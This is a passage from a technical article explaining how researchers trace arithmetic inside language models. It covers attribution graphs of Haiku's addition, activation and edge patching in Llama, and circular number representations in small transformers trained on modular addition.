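On the roughest path, the feature "add something near 57" feeds a lookup-table feature for something near 36 plus something near 60, which then feeds "sum ~92". The numbers don't match exactly (57 isn't 59, and 36 + 60 isn't 92) because each label gives only the approximate centre of a range. The feature near 57 also covers 59, and the feature near 92 also covers 95.

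A third path, between these two, produces a moderately precise estimate. Near the end, this estimate and the last digit combine in a feature labelled "sum = _95", for totals ending in 95. Within the grid, those totals are 95 and 195 (97+98, for example). This feature and the others then promote the token "95".

Some features also affect the output directly, so it receives a lot of partial evidence as well as the result of the final step. The "_6 + _9" feature directly promotes all answers ending in 5, in addition to its effect through "sum = _5". Rough-size features directly promote every number in their range.

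Lindsey and colleagues note that Haiku has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people have, but that the rest of its method is different from the one taught in schools. (When they asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the school method.)

The published diagram shows the steps that distinguish 36+59 from other sums, but it leaves out other parts the model needs to produce 95. For example, Ameisen and colleagues omitted features for "this is a math problem", which they call boring but necessary. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams account for.

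### Why a last digit and a rough size are enough

Any ten consecutive whole numbers contain exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough paths narrow the answer to the range from 88 to 97, and the last-digit path gives a last digit of 5, only 95 is left.

If the model picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate, the estimate can be off by almost 5 and still lead to the right answer. Any estimate above 90 and below 100 gives 95. For example, an estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the model picks 95. An estimate of 89 would give 85, which is wrong by 10.

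Each path can add to the logits of certain answers, and the answer that gets a large boost from both ends up with the highest total, so the model doesn't need a separate step to make this choice. In the following invented example, the last-digit path gives five points to every number ending in 5. The rough path gives five points to 92, and gives other numbers one point less for each unit of distance from 92, down to zero.

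| Candidate | Points for size | Points for last digit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 91 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 92 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 95 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 105 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Neither path alone would single out 95. The rough path gives 92 the highest score, and the last-digit path gives 85, 95 and 105 the same score. When the two paths' scores are added, 95 leads by two points, which makes it about seven times as probable as any of the next-highest answers. Ameisen and colleagues describe the real paths as interfering constructively, by analogy with waves that reinforce each other where their peaks coincide.

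The rough path has to represent more than the tens digits. A number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can be anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. In written addition, the carry from 6 + 9 determines which is correct, but a finer estimate of each operand can too. If the model estimates each operand to within two, placing 36 between 34 and 38 and 59 between 57 and 61, the sum must be between 91 and 99. The only number ending in 5 in that range is 95.

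In the published graph, the "_6 + _9" feature only contributes the final 5, and the choice of 95 over 85 comes from the size estimates. The feature could also help with that choice, because the last digits 6 and 9 determine that there is a carry.

Splitting the problem also saves a lot of memory. A table of every answer would need 10,000 entries, or about half that if 36+59 and 59+36 shared one. A table of last digits needs only 55, one for each unordered pair of digits. The size estimates also need entries, but these can be coarse because the last-digit path supplies the missing precision.

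### Why there have to be lookup tables

The last-digit path has to go through "_6 + _9". Ameisen and colleagues show that a feature for sums ending in 5 cannot take its input straight from the operands, because of what they call the parallelogram constraint.

Both a neuron and a CLT feature add up their inputs before applying a nonlinear function. If the attention weights stay the same from sum to sum, each operand contributes an amount that doesn't depend on the other operand:

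h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

Here h is the feature's total input, u(a) and v(b) are the contributions of the first and second operands, and c is a constant. The feature is active when h is above zero.

Take a feature that is meant to detect sums of exactly 5. It has to be active on 1+4 and on 2+3. Adding those two inputs gives

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2c

Swapping the second operands gives the same terms in a different order:

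h(1, 3) + h(2, 4) = u(1) + v(3) + u(2) + v(4) + 2c

The two totals are therefore equal. Both inputs in the first equation are positive, so their total is positive, and at least one input in the second equation must be positive too. So the feature will also be active on 1+3, which makes 4, or on 2+4, which makes 6, or on both.

A higher threshold doesn't help. If the feature needs an input above some value θ, the first two inputs add up to more than 2θ, so at least one of the other two must also be above θ.

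In an operand plot, these four sums are the corners of a square, with 1+4 and 2+3 at opposite corners. By the same argument, a feature that is active at two opposite corners of any rectangle must also be active at one or both of the other corners. A thin diagonal line breaks this rule, since any two points on it are opposite corners of a rectangle whose other corners are off the line.

Some features can satisfy the constraint in one step. For example, a feature for sums above 90 could use u(a) = a, v(b) = b and c = −90. But a feature for sums near 92 needs both a lower and an upper limit. If it were active on 20+72 and 72+20, it would also have to be active on 20+20 or 72+72, whose sums are 40 and 144. The rough path therefore also needs lookup-table features.

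A lookup-table feature passes because it has a separate condition for each operand. Suppose the first operand contributes 2 if it ends in 6, the second contributes 2 if it ends in 9, and c is −3. The feature is active when both conditions hold, since the input is 1, but stays off when only one holds, since the input is then −1.

Five unordered pairs of digits have a sum ending in 5: 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8. A later feature can combine the lookup-table features for these five pairs by becoming active whenever any of them is active. It then responds to every sum ending in 5 and to no others. Its operand plot is the five grids overlaid, which together fill in the diagonals.

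The constraint also suggests that the published sequence of steps is somewhat simplified. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the "_6 + _9" feature responds to the two digits in either order. A feature that took input only from the operands couldn't be active on both 6+9 and 9+6 without also being active on 6+6 or 9+9, so the real feature presumably gets some input from features in earlier layers.

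The argument proves that some step must come between copying the operands to "=" and detecting a property of their sum, but not that this step has to be a table of digit pairs. The evidence for the table comes from the features that Ameisen's team found and from what happened when they changed them.

### What happens when parts of the graph are suppressed

To test the graph, the team took each supernode in turn, flipped its activation in Haiku to the negative of its normal value, and measured the effect on later supernodes and on the answer. The main results were:

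| Suppressed supernode | Effect on later supernodes | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "_6" at the first operand | the last-digit path weakens, the size estimate mostly survives | 98 |
| "_9" at the second operand | the last-digit path weakens, the size estimate mostly survives | 91 |
| "_6 + _9" | | spread over a range of 5 |
| "sum = _95" | | spread over a wider band |

The team also suppressed the rough-size features at the operands, "~30" and "~59". This weakened the rough lookup-table features and the "sum ~92" features but did not affect the last-digit path.

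Ameisen and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the graph, and the separation between paths supports their view. Suppressing "_6" was almost certain to weaken "_6 + _9", since a direct edge connects them. It is stronger evidence that "sum = _5" and "sum = _95", which are further along, also weakened, while "sum ~92" mostly didn't. Both wrong answers, 98 and 91, are still in the nineties. There is no obvious way that a method that calculated one running total could lose the last digit but keep the approximate size.

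The exact wrong answers are harder to explain. With "_6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, although one would expect it to fall back on its rough estimate and spread its answers around 92. Ameisen and colleagues point out that 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as if the model had added the 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing "_9" should have produced 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The team warns that such numerology "must be taken with a grain of salt".

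That warning is justified, because the explanation of 98 came after the result and failed on the only other case. These tests are less convincing than the patching experiment on Llama 3 8B, where replacing the units neurons gave the 573 that the hypothesis had predicted. One reason may be the sign flip, since a feature's activation is normally zero or positive, and a negative value pushes the model into a state that it never reaches on an ordinary sum. The result shows that the last-digit features matter, but the particular digit that replaces the 5 may not mean much.

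The spread-out answers fit the graph better. If "_6 + _9" supplies the last digit, suppressing it should leave a range of numbers of about the right size, and it did. The range was narrower than ten, perhaps because the moderately precise path was still working. Suppressing "sum = _95" gave a wider range, which the team suggests comes from the "sum ~92" features.

The labels on the supernodes make these comparisons possible. Arora and colleagues also built a graph of an addition prompt, using their automatic method for grouping and describing neurons. Some of their labels name a property of an operand, like "first operand X4", but others are as vague as "correct diverse addition" or "correct two digit sums". We can't use labels this vague to predict which wrong answer the model should give when the group is switched off.

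For 15 of the groups, setting the activations to zero left 42 as the model's top answer, with a probability between 70.3% and 95.7%. Most of the remaining probability went to 18, which is probably one of the operands, since the next most common alternative was 24 and the two add up to 42. Zeroing "correct large addition" had the largest effect, raising the probability of 18 to 29.3%. Either no single group matters much on this prompt or setting a group to zero is too weak a test.

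### From one sum to ten thousand

The graph covers only 36 + 59, and a different sum activates different features. Drawing 10,000 graphs and comparing them by hand would be impractical, so Ameisen and colleagues looked for feature-to-feature connections that are the same on every prompt.

Part of each edge uses a weight that is the same on every prompt. The contribution that stays in the residual stream at one token is the first feature's activation times a fixed number. This number is the virtual weight Vₛₜ, which is the weight in the edge formula with the attention routes in Jₗ left out. The contribution that passes through attention heads depends on where they attend on a particular prompt. Virtual weights suit addition well because the add, lookup-table and sum features are all active at "=", so the steps from one to the next need no attention head. They do not show how information about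 the operands reached "=".

However, virtual weights exist between nearly all pairs of features, including ones that are never active together. Millions of features write to and read from the same residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them all apart, so their vectors overlap by accident. The team calls the resulting weights interference. For example, a large weight from a feature for French verbs to one for sums ending in 5 would have no effect if the two were never active on the same token.

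In the 18-layer model, Ameisen's team listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. The team also sampled 1,000 features that appear in addition graphs and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together.

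One remedy is to take account of how often the features occur together. The team multiplies each virtual weight by a factor based on their activations:

Vₛₜ × E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

The activations of the two features are aₛ and aₜ, and E is the average over a large body of text. If the two features are never active at once, the factor is zero and the connection disappears. Far more of the game feature's connections made sense when ranked this way. Another feature for naming games and one for ultimate frisbee ranked high under both methods.

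This correction has its own problems. It ranks some extremely small virtual weights near the top because their features occur together so often. It also removes important inhibitory connections, because if one feature reliably stops another from becoming active, the two are never active together.

For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could use a simpler remedy: they kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and looked at the virtual weights between them. They published an interactive map of 2,931 features in the 18-layer model that are prominent on two-digit sums. These features still form up to about four million pairs, but the operand plots show what each feature responds to, so a reader can check whether a connection makes arithmetical sense.

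Most of the connections between features fit the pattern in the graph of 36 + 59, so the pattern is not peculiar to that sum. Features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" features, "7 + 8" features and others of that type, as expected from the parallelogram argument. Add features feed lookup-table features, which feed sum features of various widths, and these combine into more precise sum features closer to the output. This is probably the study's strongest evidence for a general method, because the weights don't depend on any single prompt. However, the weights are those of the replacement model, and the interventions tested only a small part of the pattern in the original model.

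The graph also contains features that don't simply track a number's last digit or rough size. Some promote numbers by how they are written. One promotes numbers that start with 9, and another promotes numbers that start with 95 and, more weakly, those that end with 95. A third promotes "simple" numbers, which include small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. Ameisen and colleagues describe the whole graph as a "Graph of Heuristics", a network of rules of thumb that build on one another.

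They also caution that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation. Some of the less important features repeat at roughly regular intervals and are hard to interpret. These might be side effects of an underlying periodic representation of numbers. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes addition as a set of smaller sums that a model solves in parallel on circles of different periods.

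The smaller model's addition features are less sharply defined than Haiku's, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this could explain why it gets 1.4% of the sums wrong. If the errors come from the size estimates, many of the wrong answers should be off by exactly ten, with the correct last digit. Counting them would be an easy way to test this explanation.

The map includes only features that are active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. A feature specific to 36+59 would be active on only one or two, so the models may also have memorised some individual sums without the map showing it. The graph of a single prompt has no such filter, and a memorised answer could appear there as an early feature for 95 that skips the intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues found that almost none of the addition features represented the complete answer until the last few layers, which makes it unlikely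 that the models rely mainly on memorised answers.

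## Where in the network does the calculation happen?

Most of the arithmetic features in the graph of 36 + 59 are active at the "=" token. But because the graph takes the attention patterns as given, it shows little about how early or late the operands have to arrive there, or which heads the model needs. Researchers mostly study these questions with coarser graphs, whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs. These graphs describe the original model rather than an imitation of it, but they don't show what happens inside each MLP.

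### Swapping activations between two sums

An edge in a component graph stands for what one head or MLP contributes to the input of a later one. Activation patching can test both the nodes and the edges.

Take "17+25=", which makes 42, and "30+47=", which makes 77. A researcher runs both prompts and saves the activations from "30+47=". They then run "17+25=" again with one head's output replaced by its saved value, and see how far the model has moved from 42 towards 77. A common measure is the difference between the two logits:

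m = logit(42) − logit(77)

If patching a head lowers m from 6 to 3, the head must carry information that distinguishes the two sums, such as one of the operands. The prompts have the same format and length, so the patch changes only what differs between them. A head that only detects an addition problem behaves the same way on both prompts, so this test would miss it even if the model couldn't add without it.

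Patching the residual stream at different depths shows when information moves between tokens. Replacing the embedding of "17" with that of "30" turns 17+25 into 30+25, so the model should answer 55. The same swap after the last layer can't change the answer, because no later attention head will read that position. The swap stops working at some depth in between, and by then the model has finished reading the first operand from that position.

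Researchers test an edge by patching it, which means changing only the part of the later component's input that came from the earlier one. Rai, Geva and Yao report in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) that GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and Llama 3.1 8B has roughly a million. They could patch the edges one by one only in GPT-2.

Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy described in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2024), estimates all the effects together. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

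(zᵤ′ − zᵤ) · ∂m/∂xᵥ

Here zᵤ is the output of u on "17+25=", zᵤ′ is its output on "30+47=", and ∂m/∂xᵥ is how quickly m changes with v's input. Two forward passes give all the outputs, and one backward pass gives all the derivatives.

This resembles the edge formula in an attribution graph, where the product is exact because the connections are linear by construction. Here the product is accurate only if m changes at a steady rate between the two prompts. If a neuron is off for 17+25 and on for 30+47, its derivative in the "17+25=" run is zero, so the estimate leaves it out. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the derivative over several points between the two sets of activations.

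Researchers then average the scores over a dataset, keep the highest-ranked edges as the circuit, and give all the other edges their values from the swapped prompts. They compare the result with the whole model:

recovery = (m(circuit) − m(no circuit)) / (m(whole model) − m(no circuit))

A score of 1 means that the circuit separates right from wrong answers as well as the whole model does. Most papers call this score faithfulness, but recovery is a more accurate name because the score compares only outputs. Rai and colleagues recovered 0.93 on two-operand sums with 5% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using integrated gradients, and 0.89 using the plain estimate. The plain estimate was much less reliable on some language tasks, where a few circuits scored below zero on the task they came from.

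### A short transfer in the middle layers

An early account, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023), reports that attention moves the operands to the last token, where later MLPs turn them into a result. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds that a small set of attention heads matters most.

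This picture leaves open whether the model does any of the calculation at earlier tokens. In "17 + 25 + 12 =", for example, it could add 17 and 25 at the "25" token, where it has already seen both, and add 12 later. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing as much communication between tokens as possible while the model still gave the right answer. The tests mainly used Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, and sums of three numbers from 0 to 100.

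Their method for the early layers, context-aware mean ablation, replaces the residual stream at each token with an average:

x̃ₜ = average of xₜ over prompts of the same form that have the same token at position t

For the "25" in 17 + 25, the researchers run many sums with random first operands and 25 as the second, then average the residual stream at the "25" token after a chosen number of layers. The average keeps the number 25 and its role as the second operand of a sum, but nothing about the 17. At the last token, the average keeps only the form of the problem. If the model had already worked out 17 + 25 at the "25" token, averaging would erase the result.

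In later layers, attention-based peeking restricts which tokens each position can attend to. It sets the forbidden attention scores to minus infinity, so their weights become zero. Every token can still attend to itself and to the start-of-text marker, without which the model fails.

The researchers applied these methods in three steps. They first averaged over more and more layers, and accuracy stayed high for up to 15 layers but collapsed at 16. Next, they stopped every token except the last from reading any other token in the remaining layers, which did not reduce accuracy. Finally, they shortened the span of layers in which the last token could read the others, and found that two layers were enough.

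The remaining subgraph has three stages. In the first 15 layers, no token uses the value of any other token. In the 16th and 17th layers, the last token receives information from the operands. In the final 15 layers, the calculation continues at the last token alone. The team calls this subgraph All-for-One.

The table gives each model's own accuracy and the share of its correct answers that the same subgraph also gets right.

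| Task | Llama 3 8B accuracy | Kept by subgraph | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Kept by subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% | 95.3% | 77.1% |
| A − B | 89.9% | 98.7% | 51.8% | 88.9% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 50.3% |
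| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 88.7% | 81.4% | 77.9% |

The subgraph keeps nearly all of the full model's correct answers on three-operand problems, except for A − B + C in Llama 3 8B, which the full model usually gets wrong. Oddly, the subgraph does worse on A + B than on A + B + C. The short prompt "A+B=" may need some communication that the subgraph leaves out. Having only two operands is probably not the cause, because in Llama 3 8B the subgraph keeps all the correct answers when the prompt reads "The sum of A and B is". The subgraph loses the most correct answers on multiplication, so the other routes clearly contribute there.

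Two older models, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B, fit the pattern less well. They get only 58% and 56% of two-operand additions right. Their best subgraphs have 9 waiting layers and 7 or 8 transfer layers, and preserve 62% and 65% of the models' correct answers. Mamidanna and colleagues didn't try three-operand problems on these models because both do so poorly on them.

The early layers apparently prepare each token for its role in an arithmetic problem, and the averaging preserves this preparation. The team tried four cruder ways of isolating the tokens, such as copying the embeddings straight to the 15th layer or letting each token attend only to itself and the start marker. All four left the model unable to answer anything.

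The two transfer layers contain 64 heads, most of which the model can do without. The researchers removed heads one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least damage. On A + B + C, the subgraph was still 95.5% accurate with five heads left. Of these, one head in the 17th layer attends mostly to the first operand, and two in the 16th attend mostly to the second and third, respectively. When the researchers repeated the procedure in the otherwise intact model, it was 98.8% accurate with five heads left.

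A subgraph can be sufficient without being what the model normally uses. The intact model might also add 17 and 25 at the "25" token, then repeat the addition at the last token. The repeat of the head experiment is some evidence against a completely different route. The researchers got further evidence by blocking the last token's attention to the other tokens in a single layer of the intact model. Doing this in the 16th layer caused a large drop in performance on every task, and doing it in the 17th hurt performance on all but two. They also used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at each depth. The right answer became visible around layer 24 in both the subgraph and the intact model.

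These results make it unlikely that Llama depends on partial sums at earlier tokens, though they don't rule out redundant ones. Arithmetic differs in this respect from two-step factual questions, where earlier studies found that models resolve one step in early layers and pass the result on.

### What the last token does alone

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found nearly the same boundary in Llama 3 8B by patching. The prompts asked for sums of two numbers from 1 to 999, with answers between 200 and 999 so that each answer was a single token. At a chosen layer, Yan copied the residual stream from one prompt to another, either at the last token only or at every token except the last.

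| Depth of the patch | Copying only the last token gives the other sum's answer | Copying all other tokens gives the other sum's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to layer 16 | 0% | about 99% |
| Layer 17 onwards | 100% | about 0% |

Yan then set the output of every attention head to zero from a chosen layer onward. Starting at layer 17 reduced accuracy to about zero, but starting at layer 18 left at least 99.9% of the answers correct. (Yan's text places this change one layer earlier than the results table does, but the table fits the patching results better.) Yan counts layers from 1, so the last essential attention layer is the 17th, as in All-for-One.

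The switch is more abrupt than one would expect from the work of Mamidanna's team. If some operands arrive in the 16th layer and others in the 17th, a patch between the two should mix the operands of both sums and produce a third answer. Yan's figures show no layer where this happens. The studies used different prompts and numbers of operands, which might explain the discrepancy.

From layer 18 onwards, each step of the calculation takes a simple form:

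hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + MLPₗ₊₁(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the last token's vector after layer l. This vector is the only input to the MLP neurons, whatever rules they apply.

The safer reading of the patching is that by layer 16, which Yan calls the "result-writing boundary", the last token holds everything the model needs to produce the answer. The patching doesn't show that the result already exists by then, because copying the last token's vector would transfer the other sum's answer whether the vector contained 578 or just 347 and 231. The logit lens suggests that the answer becomes readable only several layers later.

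To study how the model represents the digits of the answer, Yan looked for directions in the last token's vector. The direction for a 5 in the tens place is a difference between two averages:

u₅ = average of h when the tens digit is 5 − average of h when it is another digit

Yan scales each direction to length 1 and edits a digit by subtracting the old direction and adding the new one:

h′ = h − β u₂ + α u₅

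The constants α and β set the strength of the edit. If the sum is 423, changing the tens digit from 2 to 5 should make the model answer 453, and Yan counts any other output as a failure. This test is demanding because the edit must leave the 4 and the 3 unchanged.

The edits work when Yan learns the directions from sums with the same next-higher digit. Directions for the tens digit learned from answers in the 400s mostly fail on answers in the 700s, so the model doesn't use one fixed set of directions for each digit. The mismatch grows with depth. Yan also computed directions for the sum of the two units digits in different tens contexts, and their average cosine similarity (1 means identical directions) fell from 0.94 at layer 17 to 0.41 at layer 28.

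Yet a single rotation takes the whole set of directions for one context almost exactly onto the set for another, with an average similarity of at least 0.99 in every layer from 17 to 28. The digits therefore keep the same arrangement relative to one another. This rotation relates one context to another, and doesn't mean that the model adds by rotating numbers. When Yan used the rotated directions for the edits, most of the lost success returned, while random rotations and rotations meant for a different context didn't help.

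The edits add less evidence for the rotation than it may seem, because Yan fits each rotation using the target context's own directions. The rotated directions are therefore nearly the same as the ones that already worked in that context. Fitting the rotation on some digits and testing it on the others would be more convincing. The successful edits show that these directions affect the answer, but not how the earlier layers work out the digits or the carries.

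### One circuit or several?

Both studies look for one mechanism that fits a whole set of prompts. Circuit discovery usually does the same, since it averages edge scores over a dataset and returns a single circuit even if the model handles some prompts differently.

Rai and colleagues show how this can mislead. They extracted one circuit from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using an equal mix of two-operand sums and questions about which object is in which box. This mixed circuit scored 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit from the sums alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and one from the boxes alone scored 0.12 on the sums. The mixed circuit was mostly the two separate circuits put together, with only 2% of its edges belonging to neither, but a reader couldn't tell this from its high scores alone.

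The same could happen within arithmetic, so the team made five versions of the task. Two used symbols, with two or three operands, and three asked for a two-operand sum in words. The team built a circuit for each version from 600 prompts and compared the five pairs of versions that differed in only one respect. In three pairs, each circuit did as well on the other version as that version's own circuit, within sampling error. In the other two pairs, only one of the two circuits did.

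Even the circuits that failed scored no more than 0.03 below the dedicated one. By this measure, one circuit covers all the addition prompts the team compared, which is far from true of other tasks. Across all four tasks and three models, only 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions.

But the circuits look less alike than their scores do. Overlap can be measured as the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. By this measure, the two-operand and three-operand circuits overlap by 0.36, and the symbolic and verbal circuits by 0.35. Circuits from two halves of the same dataset overlap by about 0.58, so sampling noise doesn't account for the whole difference.

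The team also grouped individual prompts by their edge scores, without labels for the version each prompt came from. With the number of groups set to two, the algorithm perfectly separated two-operand from three-operand sums, and did the same for symbolic and verbal sums. In one example built from such groups, the three-operand circuit worked for both kinds of sum, but the two-operand circuit worked only for two-operand sums. This result is hard to reconcile with the near-identical scores of the circuits from the original datasets.

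Whether addition has one circuit therefore depends partly on whether one compares scores or edges. Good scores are easier to get because the circuits are large. Five percent of Llama's edges is about 50,000, enough to include a shared core of arithmetic components along with many edges that matter for only one version. The five versions also differ in wording and number of operands, but they don't vary the numbers systematically. If the model treats 36+59 differently from 20+30 because of the carry, these comparisons wouldn't reveal it. A component graph might miss this difference even if the numbers varied systematically, since a neuron for 6+9 and one for 7+8 can belong to the same MLP and share all its edges.

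### Two graphs of "greater than"

Researchers have drawn a component graph and a feature graph for a simpler numerical task in GPT-2 small. The task is to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien described a component circuit for this task in *How Does GPT-2 Compute Greater-Than?* (2023). Attention heads bring the start year to the last position, where MLPs favour later years over earlier ones. Inside the MLPs, they found neurons that together promote numbers above the start year and suppress those below it. The neurons' effects change with the start year.

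Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025) returned to the task with Anthropic's method. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and drew an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. The researchers took the features with the strongest edges to the ten likeliest answers, then varied the start year and calculated which end years each feature directly promotes. Some of the features they selected for discussion were:

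| Start years for which it is active | End years it promotes |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | Above 12, and especially above 60 |
| 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 11 only | Around 11 |
| Below 27 | Low numbers, while suppressing higher ones |
| Odd years | Even numbers |
| Mostly years ending in 1 | Numbers ending in 2 |

Few of these features perform a comparison alone. The feature that promotes numbers above 60 does so even when the start year is 90, so it would promote 62 as the end year of a war that began in 1790. It helps when the start year is 1711 because nearly all large numbers are valid there. The feature that is active only for 11 resembles an entry in a lookup table. As in Haiku's addition graph, broad and narrow features seem to combine to produce a behaviour that none of them produces alone.

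The component circuit better shows how information moves through the model and what the model does across all start years. Hanna, Liu and Variengien combined evidence from many prompts and supported their account with interventions, while Goodfire chose its features from one prompt, examined only the last position and reported no interventions. But the feature graph separates influences that a component graph merges into one MLP, including some that work against the task. One of these, a feature that favours low numbers, ranked 14th of 137 in influence.

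The feature for odd start years is the strangest. It promotes even end years and suppresses odd ones, although parity is irrelevant to whether one year is later than another. It had the sixth-largest effect of 146 features on the answer "20". In ordinary text, it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as after "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, with even as the opposite of odd. This interpretation rests on matching a heatmap to some text examples, and these two kinds of evidence disagreed for several other features.

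The parity feature may have seemed out of place because the researchers named the task "greater than". GPT-2 learned to predict which year comes next, and it has to divide its probability among all the correct years: 12, 13, 14 and so on. A parity feature can affect that division without changing how well the model chooses a later year, so selecting a circuit for how well it separates later years from earlier ones would probably leave the feature out. Switching the feature off and checking whether the odd years gain probability would test this directly.

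## How are numbers represented, and how can that representation add?

Before a transformer can add 36 and 59, it has to represent each number as a vector, and the arrangement of these vectors affects how it can add. If the vectors for 0 to 99 lay along a straight line, the model could add two lengths, but an error of half a unit would make the answer wrong. If they lay on a circle, it could add two angles. Researchers first worked out the circular method in tiny transformers trained only on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

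### Adding on a circle

The last digit of a sum also wraps around, at 10 instead of 12. The ten digits fit on a circle, 36° apart. For 36+59, the last digits are 6, at 216°, and 9, at 324°. The two angles add to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, and the digit at 180° is 5. The whole number has the same position as its last digit, since 36 × 36° is three full turns plus 216°.

A network works with coordinates instead of angles. The point at angle x has the coordinates cos x and sin x, and two standard identities give the coordinates of the sum:

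cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The digit 6 is at (−0.81, −0.59) and the digit 9 is at (0.81, −0.59). The first identity gives −0.65 − 0.35 = −1, and the second gives −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The resulting point, (−1, 0), is at 180°, the correct angle for 6 + 9.

The network can find the answer by scoring each candidate digit c with cos(36° × (a + b − c)). When the answer is 5, the digit 5 scores 1, its neighbours 4 and 6 score 0.81, and 0, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

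The identities multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Adding the two operands' vectors can't produce this product, just as a feature for sums ending in 5 can't take its input directly from the operands, so the network needs a nonlinear step. An attention head can supply one because its attention weights depend on the numbers and multiply the information it copies. MLP neurons can approximate the product.

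In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder on division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. Its embeddings place the numbers on several circles, each with its own frequency k, the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds around the circle. Later parts of the network use five of these circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

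One circle would leave the answer too uncertain. If the numbers wound around it once, neighbours would be only 3.2° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. Winding 14 times moves neighbours 45° apart, but it puts numbers eight apart at almost the same point, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of 113. On the circle with k = 35, numbers eight apart are separated by 172°. The network adds the scores from all five circles. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one about −2.

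The evidence for this account is unusually complete. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely follow simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network's predictions much worse. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except those five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the parts of the logits that their explanation leaves out were hurting performance.

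The same network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, it relied increasingly on the five frequencies, while its performance on new pairs hardly changed. That performance jumped only when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. A network can therefore contain both a lookup table of memorised answers and a set of circles for the same task at the same time.

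### Two methods for the same circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this method the Clock and described an alternative. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with normal attention and others with attention weights fixed so that they didn't depend on the numbers, which left those models no easy way to multiply. Both kinds could reach perfect accuracy while representing numbers as points on circles, but those with fixed attention used the circles differently.

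The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two operands' points, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. For sums ending in 5, on the circle of last digits, the line is vertical:

| Last digits | Midpoint | Clock score for 5 | Pizza score for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
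| 2 and 3 | (0, 0.95) | 1 | 0.95 |
| 7 and 8 | (0, −0.95) | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 4 | (0, 0.59) | 1 | 0.59 |
| 6 and 9 | (0, −0.59) | 1 | 0.59 |
| 0 and 5 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The midpoint for 6 and 9 is at 270°, half of the 540° that the Clock would give, so the network still has to double the angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for neurons because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If w is the angle between successive numbers, the two methods give these scores:

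Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the operands are, not on their sum. When the operands are directly opposite each other on the circle, the factor is zero and the method fails. For example, the pairs 0 and 5 and 1 and 6 both have their midpoint at the centre, though their sums end in 5 and 7. The network needs other circles to handle these cases. With only one of its circles left, a Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and with six it got them all right.

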